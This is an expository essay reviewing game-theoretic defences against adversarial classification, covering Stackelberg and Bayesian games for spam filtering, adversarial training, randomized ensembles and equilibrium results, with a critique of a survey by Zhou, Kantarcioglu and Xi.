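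The shape of ℓ_A determines which messages change. With a linear loss, the slope is the same everywhere and all scores fall equally. With the logistic loss, log(1 + e^z) for a score z, the slope is close to 0 for innocent-looking messages and close to 1 for obvious spam. This suits email, where most legitimate senders don't try to get around filters. In one run with ρ_A = 4, the model predicted that senders would add about 15 words to the average spam message and delete about 18, but add and delete fewer than two in a legitimate one. Brückner and Scheffer also tried a worst-case loss, the negative of the learner's. It falls outside the easy case because the two losses can't both be convex unless they are linear.

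They tested the classifiers on four collections of real email, training on 400 messages at a time from the oldest mail and testing on later mail in date order. The table shows how often the logistic version was significantly better or worse than each alternative.

| Logistic Stackelberg model compared with | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support vector machine | 69 | 6 |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 57 | 5 |
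| Stackelberg model with worst-case loss | 48 | 9 |
| Stackelberg model with linear loss | 23 | 10 |
| Simultaneous-move (Nash) model | 16 | 14 |

Modelling the attacker clearly helped, but assuming a worst-case attack was again a poor way to do it. More surprisingly, accuracy was almost the same whether or not the model let spammers see the filter before acting (last row). The case for letting the learner move first is therefore mainly theoretical. The Stackelberg model doesn't need a unique equilibrium, and it requires only that the attacker respond sensibly to a filter it can observe.

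The emails are recorded as lists of which words occur, so a spammer can only add or remove whole words, whereas the model lets attributes take any value. As with the simultaneous-move model, the advantage over ordinary methods shrank as the training set grew. On the collection that covered only a few months, most methods did about equally well, probably because spammers had little time to change their messages.

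### More than one kind of attacker

Brückner and Scheffer combine all senders into a single player. A Bayesian Stackelberg game keeps different types of attacker apart. Type t occurs with probability p_t, and the learner uses classifier i with probability q_i. Each type sees the learner's probabilities and picks its own best attack, j_t. If L_t(i, j) is the learner's loss when type t uses attack j against classifier i, the learner chooses the q_i to minimize

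Σ_t p_t Σ_i q_i L_t(i, j_t)

In the made-up game from the beginning, every spammer could disguise either words or links, and the learner's best mixture of the two filters let 40 of 100 messages through. If three-quarters of spammers can disguise only words, the learner should use the link filter all the time. It lets through 20 messages from each of these spammers and 60 from each of the others, for an average of 30. If no more than half of the spammers are limited to words, the old mixture is still optimal.

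A larger game, with ten types and five possible attacks each, has almost ten million combinations of replies. A linear program can find the best probabilities for any one combination, but solving one for every combination is impractical. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2006 that finding the learner's optimal strategy is NP-hard. Paruchuri and colleagues' algorithm, DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver), turns the game into a single mixed-integer linear program. The probabilities are continuous variables, and a yes-or-no variable records whether a given type uses a given attack, so the example needs only 50 yes-or-no variables. The worst cases remain hard, but a solver can usually discard most combinations without examining them.

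### The nested game

DOBSS requires a finite list of classifiers to choose from, but a learner can set a classifier's weights in infinitely many ways. In 2016, Zhou and Kantarcioglu dealt with this by putting one kind of game inside another. The slides in Kantarcioglu and Xi's *Adversarial Data Mining for Cyber Security* divide the method into two levels.

At the lower level, the learner plays a separate Stackelberg game against each type of attacker. One type might alter only malicious items while another also alters harmless ones, and some types attack more aggressively than others. Each game has the same bilevel form as Brückner and Scheffer's, and solving it gives a classifier designed for that type.

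The learner's possible moves in the upper game are these classifiers, and the attackers' are ways of transforming the data. The learner calculates the payoffs for each classifier against each attack, then solves the resulting Bayesian Stackelberg game to find the probability of using each classifier. It classifies each new item with one classifier drawn at random according to these probabilities. Even an attacker who knows the probabilities cannot know which classifier the learner will use on a particular item.

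A Bayesian game has one attacker of uncertain type, but a filter faces many attackers at once. Zhou and colleagues use the game to represent this situation by assuming that attackers act independently. The filter's average loss is then the same whether 30 per cent of its many attackers are aggressive or it faces one attacker with a 30 per cent chance of being aggressive. The assumption fails if spammers share what they learn about a filter, which they might well do.

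Splitting the problem makes it manageable, but the upper game can only mix classifiers from the lower games. A classifier that is fairly good against every opponent may never be among them, because each lower game is solved for a single opponent. Zhou and colleagues present the method as a way to deal with "unknown adversary types", but it does so only in a limited sense, since the learner must still list the types and estimate how common each one is. They call the mixed strategy "quite effective" in the survey but give no figures for it.

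## What the survey advises and what it leaves unsolved

Zhou and colleagues close by advising that a classifier that others will attack should have at least one of three properties: attributes that are hard for the attacker to change, a conservative boundary between the classes, or some randomness in its decisions. They also advise against overfitting, or learning the training data so closely that the classifier does badly on anything new. Attackers can disguise their other items to resemble the malicious ones that an overfitted classifier misses.

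The survey supports each property with one paper, and each of those papers has at least one of the survey's authors on it. It cites the 2011 game in which the attacker leads for its advice on attributes, the 2012 support vector machine for boundaries, and the 2016 nested game for randomness. Other groups wrote seven of the ten papers that the survey describes, but it cites none of those seven in its advice.

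The other groups had also produced relevant work. Globerson and Roweis built a conservative classifier six years before the 2012 paper, and Paruchuri and colleagues were randomizing security patrols in 2008. Brückner and Scheffer's method, which trains against the attack that would benefit a sender most, beat a worst-case model on real email and doesn't fit well under any of the three headings. The survey is open about whose work it describes, and its list is a reasonable summary of what Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi had learned from their own research, but it is lopsided as a summary of the field.

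### Attributes that are costly to change

The survey treats the best set of attributes as the "most costly" set. The 2011 results do not justify so strong a claim, because the most costly of the three attributes compared did not end up with the lowest error rate.

The cost of changing an attribute is also hard to pin down, because it depends on what the attacker can use instead. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, start from a formula that Lowd and Meek had proposed for the attacker's cost:

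c(x′, x) = Σ a_i |x′_i − x_i|

Here x is the message the spammer would ideally send, x′ is the disguised version, and a_i is the importance of word i to the spammer. If every word has a weight of 1, replacing "money" with "cash" carries a penalty of 2, because one word disappears and another appears. But the message means the same, so the spammer has lost almost nothing. Li and Vorobeychik group interchangeable words and give swaps within a group no penalty. The penalty for attacks then becomes much lower, and it falls further as the groups get larger.

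They used the Enron email collection to simulate such spammers against four kinds of classifier, which used between 5 and 1,000 of 3,000 possible words. Without an attacker, using more words stops reducing a filter's error after a certain point, and normal practice is to stop there. The best number of words tended to be higher when there was an attacker. A filter that relies on a few words is easy to evade, and where there was a lot of spam, evasion could cause most of the errors.

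This seems to conflict with the survey's remark about overfitting, since dropping attributes is a standard way to avoid overfitting. But it does not refute the 2011 method, because Li and Vorobeychik chose words by how much their frequency differed between spam and good mail, not by how hard they were to change. One of their remedies is itself a way of choosing robust attributes. It replaces each group of words with a single attribute that records whether any of them occurs, so swapping synonyms achieves nothing. A learner therefore can't set a separate cost for changing each attribute, as the lending study did with its $500 per step. The survey does not cite Li and Vorobeychik's paper, which was four years old when the survey appeared.

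### A conservative boundary

The survey's "conservative strategy" combines two different approaches. One is to retrain regularly on new malicious items, which the survey calls "rather a passive response". Li and Vorobeychik also consider it a weak response, because spammers adapt quickly and someone has to label many new messages each time. If the learner pays strangers online to label them, attackers can join in and corrupt the labels.

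The other is to move the boundary in advance, as the 2012 support vector machine does. The nearest equivalent for deep networks is *adversarial training*. The learner alters each training image in the most damaging way it can find, within a fixed limit, and trains the network on the result. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, count it among the few defences that nobody had broken, but call its protection unsatisfactory. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, one adversarially trained network correctly labelled 81 per cent of unaltered images and 49 per cent of attacked ones.

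Caution also lowers accuracy on untouched data. Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, prove that if the learner gives some weight to untouched data during training, the resulting network is no worse on untouched data and no better under attack. But a learner may be losing more accuracy than it has to. Gao and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and retrained it on untouched images, letting each parameter change by at most 3 per cent. Accuracy on untouched images rose from 72.2 to 75.4 per cent, while accuracy under attack stayed at about 40.1 per cent. They used 50,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, so the gain on new images may be smaller.

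### Randomness

According to the survey, randomness helps because an attacker who doesn't know which classifier will judge an item cannot tailor the item to it. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. Items of class A all lie at 0 on a line. Items of class B, which are equally common, lie half at −1 and half at 1. The attacker can move any item by up to 1. One classifier assigns items to the left of −½ to class B and the rest to class A. Another assigns items to the right of ½ to class B and the rest to class A. The attacker can make either classifier wrong about every item. If the learner tosses a coin to choose between them for each item, the attacker has to guess which way to move the items at 0, and the error rate falls to three-quarters.

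But a learner who ignores the data and puts everything in class A is wrong only half the time, whatever the attacker does. So although the coin toss beats the two classifiers it chooses between, this third, deterministic classifier beats the coin toss. In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi, Meunier and colleagues (2023) prove that when there are two classes, for any randomized classifier there is a deterministic one that outperforms it.

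The made-up spam game from the beginning is similar. Mixing the word filter and the link filter lets 40 messages through. A single filter that blocks every message either one would block lets through at most 20, but it also blocks more good mail, which the game doesn't count.

Spam filters, virus scanners and fraud detectors usually sort items into two classes, so the theorem applies to most of the uses Zhou and colleagues have in mind. Randomness can be more useful when there are more classes. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Sammut, Pinot and colleagues (2025) constructed data on which it significantly lowers the best error rate the learner can reach.

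A learner may also be unable to train the better deterministic classifier and have only a few ready-made ones to choose from. For two classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out exactly when mixing helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be their error rates under attack, and let P be the share of items on which the attacker can fool either classifier but cannot fool both with the same change. Mixing helps only if P is larger than the difference between η₁ and η₂. The best mixture is then half and half, with an error rate of

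(η₁ + η₂ − P) / 2

If the two classifiers have error rates of 50 and 60 per cent and P is 30 per cent, the mixture is wrong 40 per cent of the time. If P were below 10 per cent, the learner should use the better classifier alone. The 40–60 mixture in the spam game doesn't contradict this, because the spammer there uses one disguise for all messages. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that Vorobeychik and Li found a similar rule in 2014 for attackers who probe a classifier with queries.

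The rule explains why a well-known defence failed. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) mixed an adversarially trained network with a second one trained on attacks against the first. They reported 55 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 42 per cent for adversarial training alone. Two other teams later broke the defence. Because the second network had no robustness of its own, Dbouk and Shanbhag's theorem implies that the pair could not have exceeded 50 per cent.

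Pinot and colleagues also proved that a randomized classifier can improve on any deterministic one, which seems to contradict the 2023 theorem. The two results may well be compatible, since Pinot and colleagues penalize the attacker for attacking and include that penalty in their comparison.

Mixtures that survive stronger tests bring modest gains. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained four networks to complement one another, and picking one at random raised accuracy under attack from 48.7 to 52.1 per cent. Four networks that were each as robust as the first could in theory have cut the error rate to 13 per cent, but a change that fools one network tends to fool the others. Averaging the outputs of four networks trained for that purpose gave almost exactly the same accuracy but took four times as much computation per image, which suggests that the main benefit of choosing at random is that it needs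 less computation.

Randomness can also make a defence look stronger than it is, because it interferes with the automated attacks that researchers use as tests. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that randomness had inflated the results of a recent image classifier. Their first evaluation was also wrong, because a bug allowed changes ten times larger than the rules permitted. The survey praises the 2016 mixture without describing the attacks used to test it, so randomness may have inflated those results too.

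### Several models instead of one

Kantarcioglu still argues against relying on a single classifier. In *No One Machine Learning Model to Rule Them All* (2025), a talk at Virginia Tech in October, he proposed training several models to detect cyberattacks, deploying them selectively according to the resources available, and updating them continuously. He was concerned with settings where both data and computing power are scarce. In a talk in March, Kantarcioglu (2026) made the same argument and also asked how human involvement can make such systems more reliable. The abstracts of the two talks give no results.

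The 2016 mixture also keeps several classifiers ready, and Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi likewise doubt that "a single predictive model" can stop every type of attacker. In 2016 the learner drew a classifier at random so that the attacker could not predict it, whereas in the talks the choice depends on what the device can run. The mixture's probabilities also stay fixed once the learner has solved the game, while the newer proposal relies on constant updating, which is closer to the retraining that Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi called passive. Kantarcioglu does not present the newer proposal as growing out of the mixture. Dbouk and Shanbhag's finding about computation would suit his setting, though, since a small device that can't run four networks at once may be able to run one of them.

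### Would an equilibrium end the arms race?

Zhou and colleagues leave open whether any defence could stop attackers and defenders from endlessly outdoing each other. They suggest an equilibrium might, because neither side would then have a reason to change strategy, but they warn that one may not exist or may be too hard to compute.

Whether an equilibrium exists is now fairly well understood. Pinot and colleagues proved that if attacking carries even a small penalty, the game has no Nash equilibrium in which both sides play fixed strategies. Whatever classifier the learner trains, the attacker has a best reply, and some other classifier does better against that reply. They could not say whether mixed strategies would help. A year later, Meunier and colleagues showed that mixed strategies do help in a game without the penalty. If the loss is bounded and meets a mild continuity condition,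 there is always a pair of mixed strategies such that neither side can gain more than a tiny amount by switching. If the learner also chooses from a finite list of classifiers, there is an exact equilibrium.

Gao and colleagues object that practitioners normally train one deep network of a given size rather than draw from a probability distribution over networks. They therefore have the learner move first with a single network of fixed width and depth, and prove that this game has a Stackelberg equilibrium. If the loss compares the correct class's score with the highest score among the wrong classes, the equilibrium network has the highest accuracy under attack of any network of that size.

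Computing these solutions is as hard as Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi feared. Finding the attacker's best reply is usually NP-hard, and Meunier and colleagues' main guarantee assumes that the learner can approximate it. Their mixtures of two, three and four networks took about four, eight and twelve times as long to train as ordinary adversarial training, and the gain was a little over one percentage point. Gao and colleagues prove that a best network exists, but in practice training stops near whatever local minimum it reaches.

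Reaching an equilibrium would not make the learner safe either. In the example with items at −1, 0 and 1, the coin toss is part of an equilibrium, and it is wrong three-quarters of the time. The proofs also assume a fixed limit on how far the attacker can move an item. A spammer who thinks of a new kind of disguise is playing a different game from the one the learner solved. The survey raises the concern that attack strategies may be "inexhaustible". A theorem about a fixed set of attacks cannot settle whether they are, so an equilibrium could end the race only among attacks that the learner had already allowed for.

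### What each side knows

The survey also asks for research on games with incomplete and asymmetric information, in which the players know different things. This includes the question of who should move first. Gao and colleagues compare three versions of the same zero-sum game. The learner's loss is highest when the learner moves first, lower when both move at once, and lowest when the attacker moves first, though some or all of these losses can be equal. In the made-up spam game, the losses are 60, 40 and 20, in that order.

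That ranking assumes that whoever leads must commit to a single choice. If the learner can lead with a mixed strategy, the attacker sees only the probabilities. By Meunier and colleagues' theorem, the learner then loses no more than if the attacker had to move first. In the spam game, the learner's loss is 40 in both cases. This is a better argument for randomness than the survey's because it identifies the benefit, which is to remove the disadvantage of going first. The argument holds only for zero-sum games. In the warning-sign game, where the spammer had costs of its own, the learner did slightly better by leading.

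The problem is harder when the learner doesn't know what the attacker wants. The nested game of 2016 requires a list of attacker types and the probability of each. Li and Vorobeychik take much of this from the training data. They treat each spam message as what some spammer wanted to send, sort the messages into 100 clusters, and use the average of each cluster as one attacker's goal. Each attacker then searches for a way past the filter with a limited number of test messages, and gives up if every disguise it finds exceeds a cost limit. The learner still has to assume the cost formula and both limits, because they can't be read directly from old spam.

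### Opponents who play badly

An attacker with a limited number of tries will often settle for a disguise that is good enough. A model like Li and Vorobeychik's can handle this mild departure from the perfectly rational player of game theory. Zhou and colleagues are more concerned with people who behave unpredictably. In their example of airport security, random patrols are best against terrorists who respond cleverly, but a fixed deployment may be better against those who don't. They warn that a defender who sticks to the equilibrium strategy will miss the chance to exploit an opponent's mistakes.

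In the spam game, suppose the spammer habitually disguises words 80 per cent of the time. The equilibrium mixture still lets 40 messages through, but using the link filter all the time would let through only 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 28. If the spammer notices and switches entirely to disguising links, 60 get through. Leaving the equilibrium therefore blocks 12 more messages if the habit continues and lets 20 more through if the spammer switches, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a switch is below 12/32, or 37.5 per cent.

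The survey advises staying with the equilibrium unless the odds are "adequately in our favor", and otherwise taking only measured risks. This is sensible, but the survey offers no way to estimate the odds. In the example, the learner would need to know how fixed the spammer's habits are and how quickly the spammer would notice a change. The learner can estimate the first from past mail, but the second is much harder to learn without trying the switch.
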